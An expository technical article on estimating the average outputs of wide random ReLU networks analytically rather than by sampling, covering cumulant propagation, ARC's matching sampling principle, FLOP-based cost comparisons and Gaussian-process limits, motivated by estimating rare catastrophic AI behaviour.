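# Heuristic estimation of the outputs of random and small neural networks

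## The estimation problem and the sampling baseline

The usual way to estimate a neural network's average output is to treat the network as a black box, running it on many sampled inputs and taking the mean of the results. Heuristic estimation instead approximates the average from the network's weights, by calculating how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. It is called heuristic because there is no proof that its answer is accurate. A method succeeds if its estimate is closer to the true average than sampling's for the same amount of computation.

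Most of the work so far concerns small neural networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, posed the problem in its present form because it wants to estimate the probability of harmful behaviour that is too rare to appear in samples.

### The network and the average

The test network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind of neural network. It takes a list of n numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and repeats. Each entry is a neuron, n is the width, and the number L of rounds, or hidden layers, is the depth. One last multiplication, with no nonlinear function after it, gives n outputs. In the notation of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*,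 the main paper on the problem, the network is

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi\big(W^{(2)}\,\phi(W^{(1)}x)\big)\cdots\big),$$

where θ stands for all L + 1 weight matrices together and φ is the nonlinear function. Their default φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero.

Every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is He initialization, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015, and the factor of 2 compensates for the ReLU. If the activations entering a layer are a₁, …, aₙ, then over random weights a neuron's weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 2/n times the sum of the aⱼ², which is twice their average square. ReLU sets the negative half of this symmetric distribution to zero, which halves the average square. The layer's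 outputs therefore have the same average square as its inputs, so signals neither explode nor die out as depth grows.

The central task is now easy to state. Given the weights θ of one network, estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal N(0,I_n)}\big[M_\theta(X)\big],$$

the mean of each of the n outputs when the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The weights stay fixed and only the input varies. This matters because most of the theory of random networks does the opposite: it fixes an input and averages over weights. With an average over weights as well, the problem would be trivial, since flipping the sign of the last matrix gives an equally probable network with the opposite output, and the answer is zero. In a single network the averages do not vanish. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so they have positive means, and the last matrix combines those means with whatever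 signs its own entries have. The randomness of the weights comes back only in the scoring, where Wu and colleagues average an estimator's squared error over several networks.

AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* describes a public contest on the same problem with two changes. The network has a ReLU after every layer, including the last, and contestants must estimate the mean of every neuron at every depth.

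### Where exact calculation stops

With one hidden layer there is nothing to approximate. Each weighted sum in that layer is a linear combination of Gaussian inputs, hence exactly Gaussian, with mean zero and a variance sᵢ² equal to the sum of the squared weights in row i of W⁽¹⁾. The mean of a ReLU applied to such a variable is sᵢ/√(2π). Means pass through the last matrix unchanged in form, so

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\theta(X)_k] = \sum_{i=1}^n W^{(2)}_{ki}\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

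Computing this takes about as much arithmetic as running the network on a single input.

The argument fails for a second hidden layer. Each neuron in that layer takes a weighted sum of rectified Gaussians, which have a spike at zero and a tail on one side, and are correlated because they depend on the same inputs. The sum is therefore not Gaussian, and the mean of its ReLU depends on the whole shape of its distribution.

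An exact formula exists in principle. A ReLU network is affine (a linear map plus a constant) on each region of input space where the same neurons are on, so one can compute each region's contribution and add them up. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) does this for inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. It expresses the density of the output as a sum of Gaussian orthant probabilities, where an orthant probability is the chance that a Gaussian vector has a given pattern of signs. But the sum can have too many terms to compute. A random square weight matrix is invertible, so every on/off pattern of the first layer occurs for some input. At width 256, the first layer alone has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, patterns.

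For arbitrary networks, even a cleverer algorithm probably could not avoid the enumeration. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, turn a logical formula with v true-or-false variables into a ReLU network with three hidden layers. The network outputs zero everywhere on the unit cube if no assignment of the variables satisfies the formula, and otherwise its average over the cube is at least about 2⁻ᵛ. An algorithm that estimates this average accurately enough can therefore determine whether the formula has a solution.

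Suppose an algorithm's error after N steps of computation were about N^(−γ) times the root mean square of the network's output. The output lies between 0 and 1, so for a satisfiable formula with average I, that root mean square is at most √I. The algorithm could then tell I from zero once N^γ exceeds 1/√I, at about N = 2^(v/2γ) steps. For γ greater than 1/2, this is faster than checking all 2ᵛ assignments. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held but unproven conjecture, in effect rules out such an improvement over brute force for formulas with long enough clauses. If it holds, γ cannot exceed 1/2, the rate that plain random sampling already achieves, even with access to all the weights. Feischl and colleagues prove slightly weaker bounds for two hidden layers and give fast algorithms for one.

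The theorem concerns the worst case. The hard networks are sparse and have weights chosen to encode a formula, unlike wide networks with independent Gaussian weights. So the theorem rules out an algorithm that beats the sampling rate on every ReLU network, but leaves open whether one can beat it on typical random networks. Feischl and colleagues list as an open question whether some relevant subset of networks allows faster algorithms.

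### Monte Carlo sampling and its price

The method to beat is Monte Carlo sampling. Draw N independent inputs, run the network on each, and average the outputs. Take one output neuron, with true mean μ and variance σ² over random inputs, and call the sampled outputs Y₁, …, Y_N. Their average has expectation μ, so sampling has no systematic error, and because the draws are independent the cross terms in the expected square vanish:

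$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tfrac1N\sum_{r=1}^N Y_r-\mu\Big)^2\Big]=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{r=1}^N\mathrm{Var}(Y_r)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The typical error is thus σ/√N, so each additional correct decimal digit requires a hundred times as many samples. But sampling is a strong default because the number of inputs and the network's depth and irregularity affect this error only through σ². At width 256, a grid with only two points per input coordinate would need 2²⁵⁶ evaluations, while a hundred samples give a typical error of σ/10.

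Wu and colleagues report their results as variance-normalized error, which is the squared error divided by σ². Sampling with N inputs has a normalized error of exactly 1/N for any network, so the reciprocal of any method's normalized error is the number of samples needed to match its accuracy. For example, the formulas above imply that always estimating zero gives a normalized error of 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47, on a wide network with one hidden layer, which is about as accurate as sampling with two inputs.

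Cost is a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), with each addition and each multiplication counted separately. Multiplying a vector by an n × n matrix takes about 2n² of them, and a forward pass, meaning one run of the network on one input, does this L + 1 times. The standard test case has width 256 and 4 hidden layers:

$$2 \times 256 \times 256 \times 5 = 655{,}360 \text{ FLOPs}.$$

The ReLUs add only about a thousand more. A variance-normalized error of 10⁻⁶, or a typical error of a thousandth of a standard deviation, requires a million forward passes, which take about 6.6 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. An analytic method that reached the same error with fewer FLOPs would beat plain sampling on this network. An error of 10⁻⁸ requires 6.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs. In general, for any fixed depth, sampling reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n²/ε².

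Sampling also supplies the reference values, since nobody knows the exact averages. Wu and colleagues ran each network on 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion. In the standard case this takes about 10¹⁶ FLOPs and leaves an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ in the reference values, low enough to judge the methods they were testing.

An analytic method can take considerably longer on real hardware than a forward pass with the same FLOP count, because a forward pass consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which GPUs perform very efficiently.

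### Means, covariances and cumulants

To replace sampling with calculation, we need a compact description of how a layer's activations are distributed. Means alone are not enough, because the mean of ReLU(z) depends on the spread of z as well as its mean. In the one-layer formula, for example, every weighted sum has mean zero, and the answer comes entirely from the standard deviations sᵢ. The spread of a weighted sum depends in turn on the covariances between the neurons that feed into it, where the covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. Means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, but describing any other distribution takes more information, and cumulants are a systematic way to record it.

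Cumulants, written κ, split the expectation of a product into pieces, one for each way of dividing the factors into groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1\cdots X_k]=\sum_{\pi}\ \prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa[X_s : s\in S].$$

The sum runs over all partitions π of the k factors, and the product over the groups S of each partition. For one variable the formula says that κ[X] is the mean. For two it reads E[XY] = κ[X]κ[Y] + κ[X, Y], so κ[X, Y] is the covariance. Three factors have five partitions:

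$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ]=\kappa[X]\kappa[Y]\kappa[Z]+\kappa[X]\kappa[Y,Z]+\kappa[Y]\kappa[X,Z]+\kappa[Z]\kappa[X,Y]+\kappa[X,Y,Z].$$

The last term is new, and the equation defines it as whatever the means and covariances don't explain. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) informally describes each term as the contribution of interactions within its groups that no finer division could capture. All cumulants of order three and higher are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

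The same variable may appear more than once. κ[X, X] is the variance, and κ[X, X, X] measures skew, the tendency of a distribution to have a longer tail on one side. For example, if X equals 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1. Since E[X²] = 10, its variance is 10 − 1 = 9. Since E[X³] = 100, the formula for three factors gives 100 = 1³ + 3 × 1 × 9 + κ[X, X, X], so the third cumulant is 72. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would have a third cumulant of 0 and an E[X³] of 28.

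Applying a ReLU to X − 1 gives an output with a true mean of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. A Gaussian approximation with the same mean and variance as X − 1 gives 3/√(2π), about 1.20, which is a third too high. Methods that treat activations as Gaussian make errors of this sort at each layer, though usually much smaller ones. Keeping more cumulants reduces these errors, but the number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, a covariance matrix with 65,536 entries, and almost 17 million third-order cumulants, many of which are equal by symmetry.

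### Where the problem came from

In this line of work, the idea of carrying cumulants through a computation goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), an ARC paper about mathematical guesswork in general. Mathematicians often estimate quantities they cannot prove anything about. To guess how many twin primes there are below N, for example, they treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent events, each with probability about 1/ln N, and get N/ln² N. Later arguments can correct this guess. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime, and the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The paper's goal is a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess. In the notation above, the estimator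 sets κ[X, Y] to zero by default until an argument supplies another value. An appendix extends this to higher-order cumulants for circuits of additions and multiplications. This method is called cumulant propagation, and Christiano and colleagues judged it inadequate as a general formalization.

For the next few years, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked largely on which coherence properties a heuristic estimator should satisfy. In 2025 it changed its approach. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC acknowledges that its earlier work had no particular benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough, and adopts the standard that a method should do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC turned this standard into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Random MLPs with Gaussian inputs were among the first problems it tried.

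The motive is to make AI models safer by using a catastrophe detector, a second program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if acting on it would be disastrous and 0 otherwise. The detector's average output is the probability of catastrophe, which training would aim to reduce. Sampling estimates this probability poorly when it is very small. An event of small probability p has variance close to p, so with N samples the typical error is √(p/N). For a one-in-a-billion event and a million samples, that is about thirty times the probability itself, and in 999 runs out of 1,000 the event never occurs and the estimate is zero. In ARC's example of how using structure can help, a detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Seeing it fire would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them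 takes about 3 million, although a million samples of a one-in-a-million event contain one hit on average, so the answer is good to an order of magnitude at best. The example also assumes that the conditions are already known to be independent, and establishing this would be the hard part in a real network. ARC calls the example simplistic and treats the problem of a model capable of fooling the detector separately.

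A random MLP has no catastrophes to detect and no learned structure to exploit. It is an attractive starting point because the question has a definite answer and every trained network begins from random weights. When the paper by Wu and colleagues appeared in 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the paper's algorithm, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, as a form of the 2022 cumulant propagation with new details that were essential for accuracy. ARC says it found those details only because it had set out to beat sampling. In the same post, ARC compares networks at initialization to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much more difficult.

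## What it means to match or beat sampling

According to the matching sampling principle, it is possible to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of compute on every network, not only on random MLPs. An estimator for a trained network may need a description of the network's structure, so any statement of the principle has to specify what information the estimator may be given.

### The principle, step by step

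The Alignment Research Center starts with a function M_θ, where M is the architecture and θ the parameters. The input x is a string of n random bits and the output is a number. Random bits are less restrictive than they look, because M_θ can begin with a generative model that turns them into, say, pictures of animals. An estimator G_M takes the parameters θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, and returns a guess at the average of M_θ(x). A first attempt at the principle reads:

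- For every architecture M there is an estimator G_M such that,
- for every setting of the parameters θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that,
- for every tolerance ε > 0, the estimator
  1. runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²),
  2. has a squared error of at most ε² Var[M_θ(x)], and
  3. is mechanistic.

The first two conditions are based on what sampling achieves with 1/ε² inputs. At ε = 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 forward passes and must come within 0.01 standard deviations of the true value. The O notation allows a constant factor, so an estimator that always takes ten times as long as sampling still counts as matching it.

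ARC limits the explanation's length because it wants to learn the explanation alongside the network, so processing the explanation should take about as much compute as processing the weights. ARC also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence if an object contained much more structure than could be described in its own length.

This version is too easy to satisfy, because π can simply contain the answer, which the estimator then copies out. ARC's repair is to ask a random question that the explanation cannot anticipate. The function gets a second input c, called the context, and the estimator must give the average over x for a random c:

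$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

With 100 bits of context there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as θ. The bound applies only on average over c. Requiring accuracy for every c would be too strong, since c could encode a program that M_θ runs on x. The explanation cannot depend on c, so the estimator would have to analyse even the worst-case program without an explanation specific to that program.

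The random MLP problem is the special case in which all the weights belong to the context. Then θ is empty, there is no explanation, and the error is an average over random weights. Success on random MLPs is therefore evidence about the estimator, but it doesn't test the part of the principle about explanations.

The tolerance can also be built into the function by replacing M with M′, which runs M on m independent inputs and outputs the mean. M′ has the same average as M and 1/m of the variance, but takes m times as much compute. An estimator that matches one run of M′ therefore matches m samples of M. Similarly, M′ can be any more sophisticated sampling method that is unbiased, with its random bits as the input. If the principle holds for M′, a mechanistic estimator can match that method too. Neither argument is quite a proof, because the estimator and its constant factor might be different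 for each M′.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, Hilton confirms that the strongest forms of the conjecture require beating any sampling method. Wu and colleagues go further and conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any estimation procedure, provided it has access to the process that selected the parameters. This conjecture, which they call bold, would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

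### Building the explanation during training

An explanation is only useful if someone can find it, so the Alignment Research Center has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters T(s). The seed represents all the randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the choice of training data at each step. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed, so it can follow the training as it happens, and produces the explanation E(s) in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator has the same time limit as before. Its error bound is the inequality above with T(s) in place of θ, E(s) in place of π, and both sides averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

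If E takes as long as T, producing and explaining a model takes twice as long as producing it alone, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe. The earlier version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited computing power, so T can choose the worst parameters and E can choose the most helpful explanation.

Neither version requires the estimator to check that the explanation is true. Suppose T tries many random settings of θ and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. E can report that this search took place, but there is no short proof that the average is high, so the estimator has to use E's report without verifying it.

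ARC has considered requiring proof but allowing the estimator |θ| times as much time, where |θ| is the length of θ in bits. The factor comes from the case where each θ gives an unrelated random function with outputs 0 and 1. The average output of the most extreme of these 2^|θ| functions is about √|θ| times as far from one half as that of a typical one. Sampling needs about 2ⁿ/|θ| inputs to detect such a deviation, and with |θ| times as much time an estimator could run the function on all 2ⁿ inputs. The standard test network of width 256 and 4 hidden layers has 327,680 weights, so the factor would be at least that large. ARC doesn't expect allowing this much extra time to be practical.

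### What counts as mechanistic

The principle would be trivial without the third condition, since sampling meets the other two on average. Loosely speaking, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from the structure of the function, while sampling generalises from examples.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates the difference with a function that has 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. The only explanation available is a crude argument that the average output should be 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1 by assuming the 100 inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 known values and keeps the default of 0 for the rest. For n = 100, this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. If the function always outputs 1, the sampling estimate is right and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong. ARC responds that a function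 that always outputs 1 must have a short explanation for doing so, and that a mechanistic estimator may return 1 only if it receives that explanation.

A mechanistic estimator may still use randomness. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one of ARC's researchers, shows this with the Liouville function, which is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we want to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, and its values at 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and gets 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start by assuming that the values average zero and are uncorrelated. It would then divide 40 by 2³⁰ and get about 4 × 10⁻⁸. If the assumption is false, ARC's view is that there must be a further argument that would correct the estimate.

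The rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, and it applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. For example, suppose we calculate the distribution of activations at layer 4 analytically, draw 100 samples from it, and find that two neurons in later layers are correlated in those samples. Concluding that they are correlated in general would break the rule, which therefore excludes many hybrid estimators, even accurate ones.

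ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton reports that very few edge cases remain and that ARC's researchers can classify most methods with confidence, but he acknowledges that the concept is not yet precise enough for outsiders to check. One edge case is in the paper by Wu and colleagues, whose method needs averages of one-variable functions under a Gaussian. These averages have exact formulas for ReLU. For the activation functions GELU and tanh, they use numerical quadrature, a weighted sum of the function's values at 100 fixed points. They concede in a footnote that this is arguably not sample-free, and hence not mechanistic, and leave the question for later. Quadrature uses no random draws, but it does infer an average from a limited number of evaluations. It relies on the smoothness of a known function, which gives some reason to expect the other values to fit the pattern.

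A mechanistic estimate can also be very crude. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models for testing such methods, gives the example of a model that chooses between 10 numbers. Before any analysis, one might guess that it is right 10 percent of the time. This guess is mechanistic, so telling a good estimator from a bad one requires a separate measure of accuracy.

### The argument for the principle

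A random sample is representative with high probability whatever the function looks like, so it isn't obvious that deduction can match sampling. The Alignment Research Center argues that any gap between a mechanistic estimate and the truth is due either to structure, which an explanation can describe, or to chance, in which case sampling has no special advantage in finding it.

A circuit of logic gates with 100 input bits and an output of 0 or 1 might have an average output of 0.49, while a simple calculation that treats the inputs to each gate as independent gives 0.5. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 inputs, which give a typical error of 0.005. If the circuit's 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of one half, so something about the circuit, rather than chance, must cause the gap of 0.01.

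One possible cause is that several gates share an input. For example, the formula (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) is true for 1/8 of inputs, but the simple calculation gives 1/16 because it treats the two brackets as independent. With an explanation that includes the shared x₂, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

Alternatively, the output may depend only on the first 10 bits, which have 1,024 possible settings, and the circuit may happen to output 1 for 49 percent of them. With so few cases, a gap of 0.01 is unremarkable, since the average of 1,024 coin flips typically differs from one half by about 0.016. The explanation should include the fact that only 10 bits matter. There is no further reason for the 49 percent, so the estimator has to find it by running all 1,024 cases, which takes less time than running 10,000 samples.

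But suppose there is only time for 512 runs. The estimator can check half of the cases and count the rest as 50/50. Each unchecked case has variance 1/4, so the expected squared error is 512 × (1/4)/1,024², or 1/8,192. Plain sampling with 512 inputs has an error of (1/4)/512, or 1/2,048, which is four times as large. A factor of two comes from not checking the same case twice. A sampling method that also knew which bits mattered, and never repeated a case, would have an error of about 1/4,096. The remaining factor of two shrinks towards one as the number of runs approaches 1,024. No method can do much better here with the same number of runs, because each unchecked output is effectively a coin flip. This is why the principle is only that estimators can match sampling in general. ARC expects a much larger advantage for trained networks, which have more structure, but this is a hope that doesn't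 follow from the principle.

The argument is hard to test because there is no independent standard for a complete explanation. If an estimator does worse than sampling even with an explanation, ARC concludes that the explanation was incomplete, so such a failure can never refute the principle. ARC acknowledges in its 2026 overview that there is no catalogue of the types of structure and no good way to encode them, and that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. It adds that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

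The principle also has a surprisingly strong consequence when the context is a random computer program with a limit on its running time. There are no parameters to explain, but a single estimator must still get ever closer to the right average for every such program as the estimator is given more time. To do this, it would probably have to search for structure by itself.

### What counts as equal cost

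Wu and colleagues compare estimators with sampling by counting FLOPs, so that the result depends less on how well the code is optimized. This favours the analytic methods, whose current implementations spend most of their running time in inefficient Python code that accounts for a small fraction of their FLOPs. When compared by running time, these methods generally do worse against sampling. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of this gap, since matrix multiplications and similar operations typically account for almost all the FLOPs in both the analytic methods and sampling. But in an appendix they write that a large portion of their method's FLOPs goes into entrywise operations, which act on each number separately, and they consider this a practical weakness.

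Wu and colleagues used the software library PyTorch, whose built-in FLOP counter omits entrywise arithmetic. They added this arithmetic to the count, which is fair to sampling because a forward pass contains hardly any of it.

A more debatable adjustment goes the other way, lowering the operation count for tables of cumulants. Cumulants do not depend on the order of their variables, so κ[X, Y, Z] and κ[Z, X, Y] are equal. At width 256, a full table of fourth-order cumulants has 4.3 billion entries, of which only about 183 million are distinct. The code stores and processes the full table, but Wu and colleagues count only the operations that an implementation without this redundancy would need. When such a table passes through a weight matrix, the count at large width includes 3/4 of the operations for covariances, 7/18 for third-order cumulants and 5/32 for fourth-order ones. In the last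 case, the computer performs 6.4 times as many operations as are counted. For entrywise operations on fourth-order tables, the ratio approaches 24. The reduced count is a reasonable measure of what the algorithm requires, but it predicts the performance of software that the team has not written. There may be even more efficient ways to exploit the symmetry, which Wu and colleagues leave out for fairness.

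The comparisons also assume ordinary matrix multiplication rather than faster schemes such as Strassen's. This doesn't obviously favour either sampling or the analytic methods, because running a network on many sampled inputs at once also uses matrix multiplication. Using plain Monte Carlo as the main baseline does favour the analytic methods, since better sampling methods exist.

The public contest uses both kinds of limit. AIcrowd's *Flopscope Primer* describes a library that calculates FLOPs from the operations performed, so budgets are the same on every machine. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* adds a cap of 120 seconds per network and forbids computation outside the library.

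An analytic estimate for a single network could be close by luck, and repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal this because it would give the same number. ARC therefore recommends averaging the squared error over models trained from different random seeds or, to use less compute, over copies of one model with noise added to the weights. For random MLPs, Wu and colleagues average over all the output neurons of five networks for each configuration.

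The reference values come from 2³⁴ samples per network, and their error very slightly favours sampling. On average, it adds about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ to the measured normalized error of every analytic method, but nothing to sampling's, which is calculated rather than measured. A method with a true normalized error of 10⁻⁹ would therefore appear about 6 percent worse than it is, and the effect is negligible for errors of 10⁻⁸ or more. The compute used to produce the reference values isn't counted for either sampling or the analytic methods, because those values serve only to score the estimates.

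## Why wide random networks are nearly Gaussian

In a wide random MLP, the pre-activations (the weighted sums that enter the nonlinear function) are close to Gaussian, so their means and covariances describe their distribution almost completely. This is true over random weights and, for different reasons, over random inputs, which is the case that matters for estimation.

### Two kinds of average

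The smallest example is a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, f(x) = v ReLU(wx), where w and v are random. If we fix x = 1 and average over the weights, the mean output is zero, because v is as likely to be negative as positive. If we instead fix w = 1 and v = 2 and draw x from a standard Gaussian, the mean output is 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. Changing v to −2 makes it about −0.80. The average over weights is zero in either case, so we can't use it to determine which of these two values is right for the network we have.

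In a wide network with one hidden layer, every sᵢ in the exact formula for the mean is close to √2, so the mean of output k is close to 1/√π times the sum of the weights in row k of the last matrix. Across networks this sum has variance 2, so the mean outputs are spread around zero with variance 2/π, or about 0.64. Greater width does not reduce this spread, so finding the mean for one network requires its weights. Wu and colleagues borrow terms from statistical physics, calling an average over weights annealed and an average over inputs for one set of weights quenched.

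### The infinite-width limit

Suppose we fix the inputs and draw the weights at random. As the hidden layers get wider, the network converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Radford Neal with proving this for one hidden layer in 1996. Both that paper and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee et al., 2017) extend the result to deep networks.

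Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, gives a proof whose main idea is short. Fix one input and suppose we know the activations a₁, …, aₙ of some layer. Each pre-activation in the next layer is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by known numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian, with mean zero and variance

$$\Sigma=\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^n a_j^2 .$$

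Given the activations, the neurons of the next layer are also independent of one another. But the activations depend on the earlier weights, so Σ is random, and all the neurons in the layer share it. (Neal's thesis incorrectly treats the neurons as independent at finite width.) Since Σ is an average over n neurons, it converges to a fixed number as n grows, and the pre-activations become Gaussian and independent. Most of the work in the proof is for deeper layers, where the aⱼ are not independent and Hanin has to show that their dependence is weak enough for the average to converge anyway. His theorem also covers non-Gaussian weights, where the Gaussian shape comes from the central limit theorem.

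The limit is fully described by its kernel K^(ℓ)(x, x′), the covariance over random weights between a neuron's pre-activations at layer ℓ for inputs x and x′. For the networks considered here, it satisfies

$$K^{(1)}(x,x')=\frac2n\,x\cdot x',\qquad K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=2\,\mathbb E[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)],$$

where u and v are Gaussian with mean zero, variances K^(ℓ)(x, x) and K^(ℓ)(x′, x′), and covariance K^(ℓ)(x, x′). For ReLU the expectation has a closed form, which *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2022) writes out for networks without biases. If ρ is the correlation between u and v, then

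$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=\frac{\sqrt{K^{(\ell)}(x,x)\,K^{(\ell)}(x',x')}}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big).$$

When x = x′, ρ is 1 and the right-hand side is K^(ℓ)(x, x). So He initialization keeps the variance the same at every layer, as it is designed to, and only the correlation between different inputs changes.

### How correlations change with depth

Dividing the last formula by the constant variance gives a function C that takes the correlation at one layer to the correlation at the next:

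$$C(\rho)=\frac1\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big).$$

Two inputs at right angles have correlation 0 at the first layer. After one hidden layer the correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32. It rises to 0.49 after two layers, 0.68 after four and 0.83 after eight. It tends to 1 as depth grows, so a very deep ReLU network gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length.

This has a consequence for the estimation problem. Write μ_θ for the mean of one output f_θ over random inputs. Its square is the average of f_θ(x) f_θ(x′) over independent inputs x and x′, so

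$$\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mu_\theta^2\big]=\mathbb E_{x,x'}\,\mathbb E_\theta\big[f_\theta(x)\,f_\theta(x')\big]=\mathbb E_{x,x'}\big[K^{(L+1)}(x,x')\big].$$

The kernel therefore gives the typical size of the mean output, but not its value for any one network. Independent Gaussian inputs in many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the correlations above apply. In a wide network with four hidden layers, about 68 percent of the mean square output comes from the mean and 32 percent from variation between inputs, so always guessing zero has a variance-normalized error of about 2.1, compared with 0.47 for one hidden layer.

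Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, determine which activation functions make correlations die out instead. They expand φ in Hermite polynomials Heₖ, which begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian. The Hermite coefficient φ̂ₖ = E[φ(z) Heₖ(z)] measures how strongly φ contains the polynomial of degree k. If u and v are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the expected product of Heₖ(u) and Heₖ(v) is k!ρᵏ, and for two different degrees it is zero. This turns C into a power series:

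$$C(\rho)=\frac{1}{\mathbb E[\phi(z)^2]}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{\hat\phi_k^{\,2}}{k!}\,\rho^k .$$

The coefficients in this series are nonnegative and add up to 1. At ρ = 0 only the first term is left, and φ̂₀ is the mean of φ(z). If the mean is not zero, uncorrelated inputs become positively correlated after one layer, and the correlation never returns to zero. If the mean is zero and φ is nonlinear, C(ρ) is less than ρ for 0 < ρ < 1, so correlations shrink at every layer.

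Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem covers nonlinear activation functions φ, with weights scaled to keep the variance constant and inputs of equal length, none a multiple of another. The covariance between the outputs for different inputs decays exponentially with depth if and only if φ has zero mean under a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets this condition, and ReLU and GELU do once a suitable constant is subtracted. For ReLU(z) − 1/√(2π), each layer multiplies a small correlation by φ̂₁²/E[φ²], or about 0.73.

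The formula for μ_θ above implies that the mean outputs of such networks tend to zero as the width grows at fixed depth. The substantial mean outputs of random ReLU networks thus come from the positive mean of ReLU itself. Tanh networks without biases have mean outputs of exactly zero at any width, by symmetry, so Wu and colleagues had to add random biases to make them a meaningful test.

### Corrections at finite width

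The output of a finite-width network is only approximately Gaussian over random weights. This is true even with one hidden layer, the case treated in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026). In that case, the hidden layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian at every width, but the output becomes Gaussian only as the width goes to infinity.

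The size of the deviation follows from the random variance Σ. Given Σ, a pre-activation z is Gaussian, so E[z²] = E[Σ] and E[z⁴] = 3E[Σ²]. Its fourth cumulant is therefore

$$\kappa[z,z,z,z]=\mathbb E[z^4]-3\,\mathbb E[z^2]^2=3\,\mathrm{Var}(\Sigma).$$

A positive fourth cumulant means that very large and very small values are more common than under a Gaussian with the same variance. Two different neurons in the same layer have κ[z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂] = Var(Σ), because they share Σ. If one is unusually large in magnitude, the other probably is too, but the sign of one gives no information about the sign of the other.

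For ReLU we can calculate Var(Σ) exactly. Doubling the activations of one layer doubles those of the next, so each hidden layer multiplies Σ by an independent random factor, the average of 2 ReLU(u)² over n independent standard Gaussians u. This factor has mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L hidden layers, the variance of Σ relative to its squared mean is

$$\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L-1\approx\frac{5L}{n}.$$

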